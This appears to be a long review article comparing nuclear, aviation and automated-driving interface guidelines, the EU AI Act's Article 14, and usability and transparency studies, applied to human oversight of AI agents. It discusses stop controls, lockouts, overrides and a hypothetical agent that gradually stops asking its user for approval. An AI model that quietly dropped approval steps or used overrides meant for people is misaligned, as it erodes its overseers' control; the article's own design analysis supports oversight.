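| Help and documentation | Holds with changes | Nuclear operators need instructions that they can still use when the computer has failed |

**Matching the real world** helps because drivers lose time when they have to decode an abbreviation. The vehicle checklist therefore recommends short messages in plain language, and it favors naming what the automation does over giving its official level number. Zhang's list goes further than Nielsen's and calls for the user's image of the system to match the model the user already has. That is good advice only if the model is right, since a display that matched the mistaken ideas of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied would have made things worse.

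**Error prevention** matters more where damage is permanent. The NRC wants to prevent a command that is harmless in one mode from being destructive in another. For example, a function key that lists files in one mode should not delete a file or start important equipment in a different one. Short replies to agents create a similar problem, because "yes" might answer a question about a date in one message and approve a deletion in the next.

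NRC applies **recognition rather than recall** to tasks as well as to equipment. An operator who has set up several identical controllers may skip a step on the next one because they remember doing it on the others. Displays should therefore show the steps of a task in progress, and the system should remind users of work they have interrupted. Someone supervising five agents could easily make the same mistake and believe they had checked one agent's plan when they had checked another's.

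**Error messages** change most when users have little time to read them. Schömig and colleagues cite a US standard under which a safety warning states the hazard, how to avoid it and the consequences of not avoiding it. A request to take over a car usually conveys the hazard and how to avoid it with a warning sign and the words "Take Over". Schömig and colleagues suggest that the user manual may be a better place to explain the consequences. The warning should also make the driver look at the danger on the road rather than at the display.

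NRC restricts one kind of error help, the automatic correction of commands. Software that changes the mistyped command "DLE" to "DEL" and then carries it out may be acceptable for retrieving displays, but NRC rules it out for controlling the plant and recommends warnings and confirmation steps instead. Language models routinely correct their users' wording, which is much of their appeal. Under NRC's rule, an agent could still guess what a garbled request means, but it would have to show the user its guess before acting on anything important.

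**Help and documentation** has to remain available during the failure it covers. NRC asks for backup procedures, on paper for instance, in case the computer that displays them fails. It also describes a system that prints a status sheet every minute, so that operators who lose the screen know which steps they have completed. If an agent explains how to shut it down only when asked in chat, people may be unable to get those instructions when it malfunctions.

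### Freedom against interlocks

The nuclear guidelines include three devices that limit users' freedom. An interlock makes users take actions in a fixed order, a lockout refuses an input that could do harm, and a lockin prevents people from ending an operation too early. The lockin most directly contradicts the "user control and freedom" heuristic, because it blocks the exit that the heuristic requires.

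The NRC says that devices that block users' actions should restrict users' authority only for a clear safety reason, because a normally undesirable action is sometimes the only way to solve a problem. The devices should show what they are blocking and why, and the system should log each time they operate. They must not start a blocked action merely because the block has cleared.

Suppose the software around an agent will not delete a database column without a verified backup. A developer orders a deletion, and the software reports that the latest backup failed its check. An hour later, a new backup passes. The software should still wait for a new order before deleting the column, because the developer may have decided to keep it.

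Whether the developer should be able to override the refusal is harder to decide. If the disk is full and the shop is about to go offline, deleting the column may be the least bad option. An override that records its use and the person responsible seems reasonable here. Giving the agent the same override would not be reasonable, because the lockout partly protects against the agent's mistakes.

The case for refusing a stop command is much weaker. People can often repair work that a halt leaves unfinished, so a lockin makes sense only for a short step that is dangerous to interrupt, such as when a shop's software switches from one database column to another.

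### Shortcuts against deliberate action

A shortcut lets an expert do in one step what a beginner does in five. For actions with serious consequences, the NRC instead calls for several steps or a control that takes more force to operate. The command should also be unlike any other, so if "Control-X" does something dangerous, "Alt-X" should do nothing.

But an added step protects the user only if it requires thought, and people can learn to press "Enter" twice as a single movement. NRC also points out that confirmation messages come at a bad moment, just after users have decided what they want. Someone who has chosen the wrong file will probably confirm that they meant to delete a file without checking which one they picked. NRC therefore recommends that the message draw attention to the goal of the action. "Delete the only copy of 60,000 addresses?" is more likely to catch the mistake than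 "Are you sure?"

An "always allow" button on an approval prompt is also a shortcut. It saves time on requests to read files but is dangerous on requests to send payments, so a designer could offer it for file requests and leave it off payment requests.

Shortcuts are valuable for stopping a system, but how easy stopping should be depends on what the system does after it stops. A car that stops steering on a highway is not safe, and the vehicle checklist warns against accidental deactivation. In the Cadillac that Schömig and colleagues describe, a driver who tries to switch off the automation without holding the wheel gets an urgent request to take over.

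### Minimalism against permanent status

Minimalist design removes what users rarely need. The safety documents call for mode indicators and alarm panels to stay on display even if they are rarely needed, because an operator who needs them may not know it. A driver may look at the mode indicator for a moment on each trip, and an alarm panel in a well-run plant may stay dark for weeks. The vehicle checklist counts it as a fault if a pop-up message hides the mode.

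The same documents limit clutter. The vehicle checklist allows at most five colors for system states and four pieces of information per message. When a nuclear display has no room for every alarm, the NRC suggests showing the most important ones, or a single symbol indicating that there is a relevant alarm. Minimalism still applies, but what stays on the display depends on how much harm could follow if the operator did not see it.

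This test does not settle every case. The Tesla in the 2019 workshop showed an animation of the surrounding traffic. Schömig and colleagues report that the animation might improve drivers' awareness, or might distract them and encourage too much trust, and they put off writing a rule until there was more research. The same doubt applies to a live animation of an agent clicking through windows.

### Consistency against systems that adapt

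Consistency between products affects safety when people switch between them. In the Tesla, a blue path on the display meant that the automation was active. In the Cadillac, a blue steering wheel meant that the automation was on standby and no longer steering. A driver used to the Tesla could have thought the Cadillac was steering when it was not. An evaluator using the checklist might miss this problem, because the checklist covers consistent colors within a car and agreement with common conventions, and there is hardly a common convention for blue.

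Similarity between tasks can cause errors. NRC describes how people who intend to do a rare task can slip into a frequent one that starts with the same steps. It advises designers to draw attention to the point where the two diverge. For the same reason, a good interface would have deliberately made the rehearsal and the live run of the address migration look different.

Adaptive automation, which takes on more or less of the work as conditions change, is a bigger challenge. NRC sees benefits in it, such as relieving overloaded operators. Operators who change the level of automation themselves know about the change, but they may be too busy to make it when it would help most. An automatic change may be better timed, but operators may not notice it. NRC's answer is to define everyone's role in advance, notify operators early enough to block an automatic change, and confirm the change afterward.

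An agent that gradually stops asking for approval because its user always agrees is adaptive automation with none of these protections. It could keep them and still adapt, for example by telling the user that from Monday it will archive newsletters without asking, and including a button to refuse. Its behavior would change, but the way it changes would stay consistent, which is probably as close as a system that learns can come to satisfying this heuristic.

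### Undo where the action is physical

The medical list recommends reversible actions partly because they encourage users to learn by exploring. On an infusion pump, only the settings are reversible. A nurse can correct the rate but can't remove the drug the patient has already received, so exploring belongs in training, on a pump that is not connected to anyone.

NRC also warns that an undo feature that sometimes fails can be worse than none, because people come to rely on it. Operators may delete files more freely if they believe they can recover them. An agent's interface should therefore not put the same "Undo" button next to a renamed file and a sent email, even if the email's button does something useful like sending a correction.

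When an action can't be reversed, designers can still delay it. The NRC mentions slowing or deferring the system's response, which gives people time to catch a wrong input. It also mentions sending complex inputs to a holding file for review before they take effect. It treats slowing and deferring as additions to error prevention, never as the only protection.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

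The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and helping to run critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behavior
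- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Nielsen's third heuristic calls for an exit, while the last of these requirements also calls for the exit to lead to a safe state. The provider has to work out what that state is, which may be difficult when an agent is halfway through a batch of payments. Article 14 sets no time limit for the halt and does not explicitly require the stop to work when the model ignores messages. It also includes a duty to keep people aware of over-reliance, but does not specify what to do if awareness does not help. Green's review of oversight policies gives reason to doubt that awareness will be enough.

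Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. If each person wrongly accepted half of all false matches, independently of the other, a quarter would get past both, but the second check would add almost nothing if both trusted the machine.

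These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU's Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, had entered into force and postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An email or coding agent usually falls outside both groups, but an employer who uses one to rank job applicants may bring it into the first.

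### What a design rule proves

The sets of rules differ in how binding they are. The flight deck rule is law, and a manufacturer must show that its equipment meets it. But the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) describes only "an acceptable means" of doing so, as does the European guidance in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. The nuclear guideline is weaker still, since the NRC states that its criteria are not requirements and that reviewers may accept a design that departs from them.

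A rule in a standard is fairly good evidence that specialists think a problem is real and agree on a sensible response. NRC gives the source of each guideline, which makes this easy to check. Most of its rules on automation come from a single 2015 technical report, so the number of rules isn't evidence of many separate findings. NRC also did not write detailed guidelines where it judged the technical basis too thin. A missing rule may therefore reflect a lack of research, as with overriding an automated car, and is weak evidence that the subject is unimportant.

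Having a rule does not prove that people perform better or come to less harm under it. The US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew*, an official summary of the flight deck rule, says that the new requirements "will enable" crew members to detect and manage their errors. This was a plausible prediction, but nobody could have measured the effect when the rule came out. An inspector can confirm that a car displays its mode continuously without learning whether drivers look at the display. Schömig and colleagues therefore want their checklist to complement user tests, not replace them.

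The flight deck rule also assumes that the controls are used by "qualified flightcrew members trained in their use". An office worker who has never practiced taking over from an agent may benefit little from a well-designed takeover control. Meeting these rules is therefore better seen as a minimum for agents than as a guarantee.

The vehicle test procedure starts with a list of every possible system state and every change between them, and the experts then drive through the relevant ones. Designers can make such a list for the software around an agent, where the states could include planning, rehearsing, working on live data and paused, but they cannot list everything a language model might do in each state.

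## What expert inspections and user surveys show

Most of the evidence on the new rules for AI products comes from two inexpensive methods, expert inspections and surveys in which ordinary people say which product they prefer and how they would feel using it. These methods measure only the two lowest outcome levels, not whether people supervise an AI system better or stop it sooner.

### What inspectors found in AI products

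For Microsoft's inspection, Amershi and colleagues chose two popular products in each of ten categories, such as email and voice assistants. Each of the 49 practitioners examined one AI feature of one product. For every guideline, they gave examples of the product following or breaking it, or explained why it did not apply.

The team ended up with 785 responses: 313 applications of a guideline, 277 violations, 89 neutral examples and 106 cases of "does not apply". This shows that practitioners could recognize the guidelines in real products, which was what the team wanted to know. The totals are a poor measure of how usable the products were, because practitioners chose which examples to report and earned more, from $50 up to $70, for illustrating more of them with screenshots. The team also had to interpret some "does not apply" answers. It removed 73 that meant the practitioner could not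 find an example, and counted another 20 as violations because they meant the product broke the guideline.

Guideline 11, "make clear why the system did what it did", was among the most often violated, and few practitioners thought it did not apply. One wrote of a shopping site's recommendations, "I have no idea why this is being shown to me." Another complained that a navigation app labeled its route the best without giving any criteria. Practitioners also found more violations than applications of the guidelines on making clear how well the system works and on providing global controls. The products did better at making clear what they could do and at remembering recent activity.

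Some guidelines were hard to judge in a single session. Under Guideline 10, a system should do less when it is uncertain, but practitioners could not easily tell when it was. Guideline 14 is about cautious updates, and a product may not update during an inspection.

In an inspection by Zhu and colleagues, three evaluators scored nine agents from −2 to +2 on each of the team's 14 principles. ChatGPT averaged +1.14, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code +0.43, and Character.ai, a service for chatting with AI characters, −0.36. The nine agents averaged −1.22 on preventing unhealthy dependency, which is low enough to justify a closer look at how these products affect people who use them every day.

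The averages for individual agents count every principle equally, so they are not a safety ranking. An agent with +2 on 13 principles and −2 on shared control would average +1.71, well above ChatGPT, even if its users had no good way to override it. The scores also don't account for how much harm a weakness can do. Poor controls matter more in an agent that can change a user's files than in one that only chats.

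Roundtree (2025), in *AI Tool Compliance Reporting*, studied 76 reports on algorithmic tools used by New York City agencies, rather than the tools themselves. A program matched each report to whichever of Nielsen's ten heuristics had the definition closest to the report's wording, and human coders checked the matches. Four heuristics received 14 reports each: visibility of system status, user control and freedom, minimalist design, and help and documentation. Consistency received ten, recognition seven and error prevention three. Roundtree concludes that the agencies attend to transparency and user support but could do more to reduce errors.

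The examples do not support that conclusion. One report under "aesthetic and minimalist design" describes software that computes a "minimum spanning tree", a mathematical structure that the city uses to trace links between strains of Legionella bacteria and that has nothing to do with simple screens. The program also had to choose exactly one heuristic for each report, so a tool that followed none of them would still count towards one. Roundtree's counts describe the language of the reports and do not reach even the lowest outcome level, because nobody inspected the tools for problems.

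### Whether a specialized list finds more problems

In *Heuristic Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Langevin, Lordon and colleagues (2021) adapted Nielsen's ten heuristics to software that holds a conversation, adding rules on trustworthiness and on keeping track of what the user has already said. To compare the two lists, they had one group of evaluators inspect such software with the new list and another group with Nielsen's.

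They tested two products. The first was an add-on for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant that reads and sends workplace messages, and the second was a text chatbot that asks hospital emergency patients about needs such as housing. The team combined the problems participants reported with those it found itself, removed any that were misunderstandings, and counted how many of the remaining problems each group had found.

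| Test | Evaluators per list | Found with the new list | Found with Nielsen's ten | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant | 6 | 30 (71%) | 23 (55%) | 42 |
| Chatbot, before revision | 6 | 23 (43%) | 29 (55%) | 53 |
| Chatbot, after revision | 4 | 35 (56%) | 28 (44%) | 63 |

The new list did better on the voice assistant and worse on the chatbot. The team then reworded the list to cover the problems it had missed and tested it on the same chatbot with different evaluators. This is a sensible way to improve a list, but the team already knew this chatbot's problems when it made the changes, so the better result is weak evidence that the list would beat Nielsen's on an unfamiliar chatbot.

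The groups in the last test were also small and not quite equal. The four people with the new list rated their experience with heuristic evaluation at 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.75 for the four with Nielsen's, although both groups had done about the same number of evaluations. Four evaluators who had used Nielsen's list on the chatbot in the earlier round found 24 of the 63 problems, while the later four found 28 with the same list. A change of evaluators can therefore shift the result by four problems, so the difference of seven between the lists is suggestive at best.

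The new list's advantage was mostly in finding minor problems. Four of the researchers rated the seriousness of each chatbot problem from 0 to 4. In the last test, evaluators using the new list found 24 problems rated above 2, compared with 21 for those using Nielsen's. Langevin and colleagues accept that the extra problems were mostly less serious, but argue that knowing about small problems helps designers avoid making them worse.

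One of their changes would be a mistake for agents. Nielsen's "user control and freedom" heuristic requires a "clearly marked 'emergency exit'", but the new version requires only "an option to effortlessly leave" an unwanted state. The team reasoned that a voice interface has no obvious place to mark an exit and that people ask to leave in different ways. Leaving the exit unmarked works for a chatbot that collects survey answers, but an operator who sees an agent deleting the wrong files needs it clearly marked to find it immediately.

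### Why evaluators disagree

Different evaluators tend to report different problems in the same interface, which researchers call the evaluator effect. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The Evaluator Effect*, reviewed 11 studies of three common evaluation methods. They measured agreement between two evaluators as the number of problems both reported divided by the number at least one reported. Average agreement ranged from 5% to 65%.

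An experiment by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) shows that evaluators disagree even when they see the same events. Four evaluators watched the same video recordings of people using a program and together reported 93 problems. All four found only 20% of these, and 46% were each found by only one evaluator.

Microsoft's data fit this pattern, although they do not include a rate of agreement. Two or three practitioners examined most products, yet the team removed only 55 duplicate examples and kept 679, so roughly one example in 13 repeated another. The overlap was low partly because the study asked practitioners only for examples of each guideline, not for a complete list of problems.

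They also disagreed about whether a rule was relevant. One practitioner thought that a navigation app could not be biased "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another noticed that a navigation app assumed a single walking speed, as if every user were healthy. One saw no bias in a voice assistant, while another objected that its default female voice reinforced the stereotype of a female secretary. Amershi and colleagues recommend using evaluators from varied backgrounds for this reason. However, pooling their reports does not establish whether a reported problem is real.

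Some problems that evaluators predict never trouble users. None of these inspections included a test of its findings with users, so the number of such problems is unknown. Langevin's team kept each reported problem on its master list unless it judged the problem a misunderstanding or too vague. A set of heuristics that encourages evaluators to report more problems will therefore tend to look better in comparisons, even if some of the extra reports are false alarms.

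Researchers also often test their own lists. Langevin's team wrote the new heuristics, decided what counted as a problem and rated its severity. In the first round, it compared only the six evaluators in each group who had found the most problems. The three evaluators in Zhu and colleagues' study had helped write the principles, so they already agreed on what "negotiate shared control" meant, and outsiders might give quite different scores. Microsoft's study is stronger because people outside the research team did most of the judging, although the team recruited them through mailing lists at a large software company. In a better test, researchers with no stake in either list would use a new product and compare the inspectors' reports with problems that users actually had.

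### Asking users about a guideline followed and broken

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023), Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues surveyed the public about Microsoft's guidelines. Building working products that followed or broke each guideline would have been expensive, so the team wrote short descriptions of fictional office software. Each of 18 surveys compared a product that followed a guideline with one that broke it. For guideline 9, for example, both products suggested slide layouts, but only one let the user edit them afterwards.

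Each participant in a survey read descriptions of two products. Some read that the software sometimes made mistakes but worked well "most of the time", while others read that it only "sometimes" worked well. They rated each product on seven-point scales for trust, feelings such as being in control, and qualities such as usefulness. They then saw the descriptions side by side and chose the product they would rather use.

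The team recruited 1,300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Two surveys failed, and some people did not pass an attention check, which left 1,043 participants in 16 surveys, with 60 to 69 in each. Overall, 87% preferred the product that followed the guideline.

The team measured effects on the ratings with generalized eta squared, which estimates the share of the variation in ratings that the guideline accounts for. An effect of 0.02 counts as small, 0.13 as medium and 0.26 as large. An effect of 0.32 on feeling in control means the guideline accounts for about a third of the variation in that rating.

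| Guideline | What the product that followed it did | Share who preferred it | Effects on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | Offered an explanation for its charts | 98% | Trust 0.14 |
| 7. Support efficient invocation | Had a button to request slide designs | 97% | Control 0.21 |
| 10. Scope services when in doubt | Offered several words when unsure which one the user was typing | 94% | Control 0.20, trust 0.09 |
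| 9. Support efficient correction | Let users edit a suggested layout | 93% | Control 0.32, trust 0.20 |
| 8. Support efficient dismissal | Had a button to dismiss slide designs | 92% | Control 0.23 |
| 18. Notify users about changes | Announced a change in how it sorted email | 90% | Control 0.03, trust 0.02 |
| 17. Provide global controls | Let users mark contacts as important | 89% | Control 0.10, trust 0.05 |
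| 1. Make clear what the system can do | Listed what a presentation coach would comment on | 86% | None statistically significant |
| 5. Match relevant social norms | Suggested changes politely | 74% | Feeling secure 0.02 |
| 4. Show contextually relevant information | Defined acronyms as the user's workplace does | 61% | None statistically significant |

Li and colleagues warn against using such figures to rank the guidelines, because each survey described a different product or feature. The table does show that people can prefer a product without rating it much higher. People chose the presentation coach that listed its abilities 86% of the time, but the list had no statistically significant effect on any rating.

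Participants who preferred the product that broke the guideline often had good reasons. For guideline 4, 39% chose standard dictionary definitions over ones tailored to their workplace. Some did not want software to narrow their options, and others worried it was reading their data. For guideline 5, 18 of 69 people preferred a writing assistant that said "You made a mistake", and 13 of them liked its tone. One thought it sounded confident, "which makes me trust it more than I trust myself". Trusting a suggestion because it sounds confident is a step towards over-reliance, since the suggestion may still be wrong.

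The two failed surveys are especially useful for judging inspections. In Microsoft's inspection, the music service's phrase "we think you'll like" counted as a clear application of guideline 2, which is about making clear how well the system works. Li's team tested nearly the same hedge, with one product offering "designs you might like" and the other "designs you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the products apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product might perform. A product could therefore pass an inspection on guideline 2 even if most of its users do not learn from the wording how well it works.

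The other, opposite failure involved Guideline 16, under which a product should convey the consequences of users' actions. To break the guideline, the team described a product whose "like" and "dislike" buttons only changed color, while the rival product displayed a message. But 47 of 62 participants treated the color as feedback, and 17 preferred it to the message. An inspector who shared the team's view would have reported a violation that did not bother those users.

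Describing the software as less reliable barely changed the effect of following a guideline. Only guideline 13, learning from user behavior, showed an interaction large enough to count as a small effect (0.03). When the software was described as performing poorly, following this guideline did more to make people feel secure and willing to use the product. The other guidelines may still work differently for good and bad AI. Li and colleagues suspect that their descriptions were too weak, because reading that software "sometimes" works well does not reproduce the frustration of using it.

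The choice of products and participants also limits the findings. The team used office software because it thought that experts, not consumers, should evaluate high-risk products such as autonomous vehicles. All participants were in the United States, and 82% supported developing AI, which made them more favorable to it than the general public. In several surveys, the product that followed the guideline had an extra feature. For guideline 7, 33 of the 58 people who preferred that product said they did so because it gave them the option to ask for design help. The description mentioned no drawback, such as a more crowded screen, so the survey partly measured whether people would like an extra feature with no stated downside.

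### Differences that the averages hide

Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction*, reanalyzed the ratings of 1,016 of these participants to see whether the guidelines helped everyone equally. The participants had also answered 36 questions about five cognitive styles: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, reasons for using technology, way of taking in information, and preference for learning step by step or by tinkering. For each style, the researchers split each survey's participants at the median and compared the two halves.

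They reported 114 instances of unequal results across 15 of the 16 surveys. Sometimes one half gave lower ratings only when the product broke the guideline. Sometimes both halves liked the improved product, but one benefited more. In the remaining cases, the same half gave lower ratings to both products.

About 86% of the instances (the paper gives the count as both 98 and 99) concerned people at one end of each scale, such as those who were cautious about risk or less confident with computers. About half of the women and a third of the men were at that end on at least three of the five styles. A design that suits confident tinkerers may therefore suit men better on average.

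The number 114 is less impressive than it looks. Five styles, 16 surveys, ten ratings and two products gave 1,600 possible comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 80 would appear significant even if cognitive style made no difference. Anderson and colleagues tested only the comparisons that showed a visible difference in plots of the data, which removes few false positives. They corrected for multiple tests only when they had tested more than half the ratings for one product in a survey. The direction of the results is better evidence than their number, because chance alone would not consistently favor the same end of each scale.

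Some of the gaps that the researchers describe as closed had barely changed. When the spreadsheet product offered no explanation, cautious participants felt less in control than risk-tolerant ones by 0.54 standard deviations. With an explanation, the gap was still 0.45, just small enough to no longer be statistically significant. For the tool that defined acronyms, the gap in how certain participants felt was wider when the tool followed the guideline. Cautious participants trailed by 1.3 points on the seven-point scale with the standard dictionary, and by 1.7 with the workplace definitions.

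Closing such a gap is not always an improvement. All the descriptions said the software sometimes made mistakes, so a suspicious user may have been judging it correctly. If a redesign made cautious people as trusting as everyone else without reducing the errors, the ratings would become more equal, but more people would rely on wrong results.

### Why a preference is not evidence of safer use

Suppose a survey described two email agents, identical except that one had a "Stop" button. Nearly everyone would probably prefer the agent with the button and say it made them feel more in control. Their answers could not show whether the button halts the agent, or whether people would notice the agent deleting the wrong emails in time to press the button.

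In the survey on explanations, participants trusted the software more when its description said an explanation was available, even though they never saw one. The increase was very slightly larger when the software performed poorly. An explanation can make an unreliable system safer by helping people catch mistakes, but only if they read it. Li and colleagues call the result concerning because users may come to trust a system too much.

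People can also feel more in control when software takes over a decision. For guideline 3, participants compared an email program that held back notifications when it detected that the user was busy with one that showed them as messages arrived. They felt more in control with the program that held notifications back, with an effect of 0.16. They may have meant control over their own attention, which is a real benefit but differs from being able to direct or stop the software.

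People may even supervise the less popular product more carefully. In the survey on guideline 17, one participant chose the email program without the setting for important contacts because it came with no promise that might be broken. The participant expected this program to fail and wrote, "I would be watching it more closely and manually monitoring it." A single comment cannot show how common this reaction is, but in a survey that counts preferences, such vigilance would count only as a vote against the guideline.

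Li and colleagues defend their method by citing studies in which people's attitudes towards described situations predicted what they later did. That is a good reason to use such surveys to estimate which products people will accept or to find out early that a warning is too subtle, but not to study errors that users overlook, because people cannot report in advance what they will fail to notice.

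## Controlled experiments on status displays and manual control

Controlled experiments put people in charge of an automated system and measure what they do, so they can record errors that people would not report in a survey. Researchers have run such experiments on cars, drones, ships and nuclear control rooms. These studies measure task performance, the third outcome level. Nearly all use simulated automation that follows a script, so applying their results to AI agents takes some care.

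### Following the checklist and breaking it

The most direct test concerns the checklist for automated vehicles. In *Empirical Validation of a Checklist for Heuristic Evaluation of Automated Vehicle HMIs* (2020), Forster, Hergeth and colleagues compared two versions of a car's human–machine interface (HMI), its displays and controls. In a driving simulator, 57 people each completed two 15-minute drives, one with each version, in random order. The simulated car steered and braked by itself but sometimes needed the driver to take over.

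One version complied with the checklist, while the other deliberately broke five of its items, on signaling changes of state, contrast, readability, standard symbols and conventional colors. Eight specialists confirmed the difference, rating compliance at 5.3 out of 7 for the first version and 2.3 for the second. On each drive, participants switched the automation on and off and received two requests to take over, each beginning 20 seconds before the car reached its limit.

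Drivers rated the version that complied with the checklist substantially higher for usability and acceptance. They also operated the automation better with it, according to the researchers' observations.

This is good evidence that the five items matter as a group, but it does not show which of them caused the difference. Poor contrast alone might explain much of the difference. The experiment also compared a good design with one the researchers had deliberately made worse, so it cannot show that the checklist improves on what a competent designer would do without it. All the participants worked for BMW or its partners, and 48 of the 57 were men. Because everyone saw both versions, some may have guessed which one they were supposed to prefer.

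Trust ratings also differed between the versions, although the car drove the same way with both. This result is a warning as well as a success, because a clear display can make people trust the automation more even if the automation is no better.

Albers (2024), in *Usability Assessments in User Studies on Human-Machine Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, gave each driver only one version of the interface so that drivers would not compare the two. The noncompliant version broke eight checklist items. For example, it showed urgent warnings only on the instrument display, whereas the compliant version added sounds and flashing lights on the steering wheel. Six specialists inspected both versions and reported 35 violations in the noncompliant one and 10 in the compliant one. They rated 26 of the 35 and three of the 10 as serious.

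Albers also measured mode confusion by giving drivers a visual search task on a tablet, which they were allowed to do only at the highest level of automation. A driver who worked on the tablet at a lower level was either breaking the rules or mistaken about the mode. The instructions explained what each level could do but not what the buttons did, so the drive tested whether people could understand the interface the first time they used it.

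Albers ran the same experiment in a simulator and in a real car on a test track. The results had relative validity, meaning that differences between the interfaces pointed in the same direction in both places, but not absolute validity, because the values themselves differed. Albers concluded that problems found in the simulator would probably be more pronounced on the track. This supports using simulators to decide which of two displays is better, but not to predict how many drivers will make a mistake on the road. However, Albers also cites a review in which more than a third of the studies that compared driving speeds found neither relative nor absolute validity.

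These experiments tested displays much more than controls. Two of Albers's specialists criticized how the buttons worked, but technical limits prevented any change, so both versions kept the same buttons.

It also matters that the researchers watched people drive, because people can like a system that they use poorly. In *Learning to use automation*, 55 people switched repeatedly between manual driving and two levels of automation. After the first block of trials, how much they liked the system no longer predicted how well they used it. Albers describes a more extreme case from a usability test in Singapore. A participant failed a set of tasks, cried and gave up, then gave positive feedback in the interview.

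In *Learning to use automation*, most measures improved with practice along the usual learning curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Switching back to manual driving and errors at the higher level of automation did not follow this curve. Designers should therefore not assume that users will learn to take over just by using a system every day.

### What added transparency does

Experiments on transparency usually keep the automation the same and vary how much it reveals. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct unmanned air, ground and sea vehicles to defend a base. For each mission, software recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. The first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software lacked information the participant had, such as a commander's intentions.

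Every participant worked at three levels of transparency that followed Chen and colleagues' model, from basic information about the plans up to reasons, predicted outcomes and uncertainty. As transparency increased, participants more often accepted the first choice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Their workload and response times did not increase.

Few experiments since have produced such a clear result. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. The table shows how many studies reported each finding.

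| Measure | Better with more transparency | Worse | Other studies that measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 5 of 9, on at least one measure or in one experiment | None | No effect |
| Accuracy of decisions about the automation's proposals | 3 | None | 3 found no difference |
| Response time | 4 faster | 1 slower | No clear effect |
| Mental workload | 4 lower | 2 higher | No effect |

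Added transparency improved awareness and accuracy in about half the studies that measured them and did not reduce either. These counts don't measure the size of the effects. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and a study of ten people that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. Twelve of the 17 studies used students or other people without expertise in the work.

Workload increased slightly in both studies. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, participants reported more physical effort, which the researchers attributed to extra reading.

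Results for situation awareness depend partly on how researchers measure it. One common method is to pause the simulation and ask participants factual questions, such as where a vehicle is heading. Another is to ask them to rate their own awareness. In one experiment that used both, transparency improved participants' factual answers but not their self-ratings. People may know more without feeling better informed, and the reverse is probably possible too.

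Transparency helped most consistently when people judged proposals, or when they supervised automation and could intervene. The results were unclear when people only watched, partly because most of those studies gave participants no task that researchers could score.

The most relevant studies for AI agents are Skraaning and Jamieson's three nuclear control room experiments with licensed operators, which Van de Merwe and colleagues include in their review. In the first two experiments, automation controlled individual components, and the transparent displays showed its activity next to the equipment involved. With these displays, operators had less workload, reacted faster to faults and noticed more deviations. Their awareness also improved in the second experiment, when spoken messages explained both what equipment had failed and why.

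In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant by itself, and separate screens showed what it was doing, what it had done and any alerts. The screens did not improve operators' awareness or workload. Operators with the screens noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked less information than those without. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not monitor both the plant and the agent, and that the screens drew their attention away from the plant.

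The third arrangement closely resembles a coding agent whose activity panel sits beside the software it is changing. A developer who reads the panel may follow the agent but miss what is happening to the database. The two successful experiments suggest showing the agent's activity where the operator already looks, for instance by marking changed records in the database view.

More recent work with trained users is moderately encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret the output of a system designed to avoid collisions and groundings. The dissertation that includes this line of work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload.

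Researchers still disagree about how much uncertainty to show. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reported two experiments in which more transparency increased trust up to a point, but adding uncertainty did not increase it further. A review by DST Group, the Australian defense research organization, found conflicting results on usability. Mercado's participants rated usability higher when the display included reasons and uncertainty, but in a study by Stowers and colleagues, adding uncertainty lowered the ratings. Neither the lack of added trust nor the lower usability ratings is a reason to hide uncertainty, because a warning can be useful even when people dislike it.

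### More accurate decisions, weaker checking

*Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues that combined experiments on normal operation and on automation failures. Transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and it improved situation awareness. It also made people depend more on the automation.

People can depend more on a system without over-relying on it. If the system is usually right and they reject too much of its advice, depending on it more will improve their decisions. But they may also accept more of its wrong advice. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) cites several experiments in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with automation. In some of these, people rejected wrong advice no more often than before, and in others they rejected it less often.

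Average accuracy can hide an increase in the number of wrong recommendations that operators accept. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. With a plain display, the operator accepts 80 of the right ones and rejects 6 of the wrong ones, making 86 good decisions. With a more transparent display, the operator accepts 88 of the right ones but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones, making 92 good decisions. Accuracy rises by six percentage points, but the operator accepts 6 wrong recommendations instead of 4.

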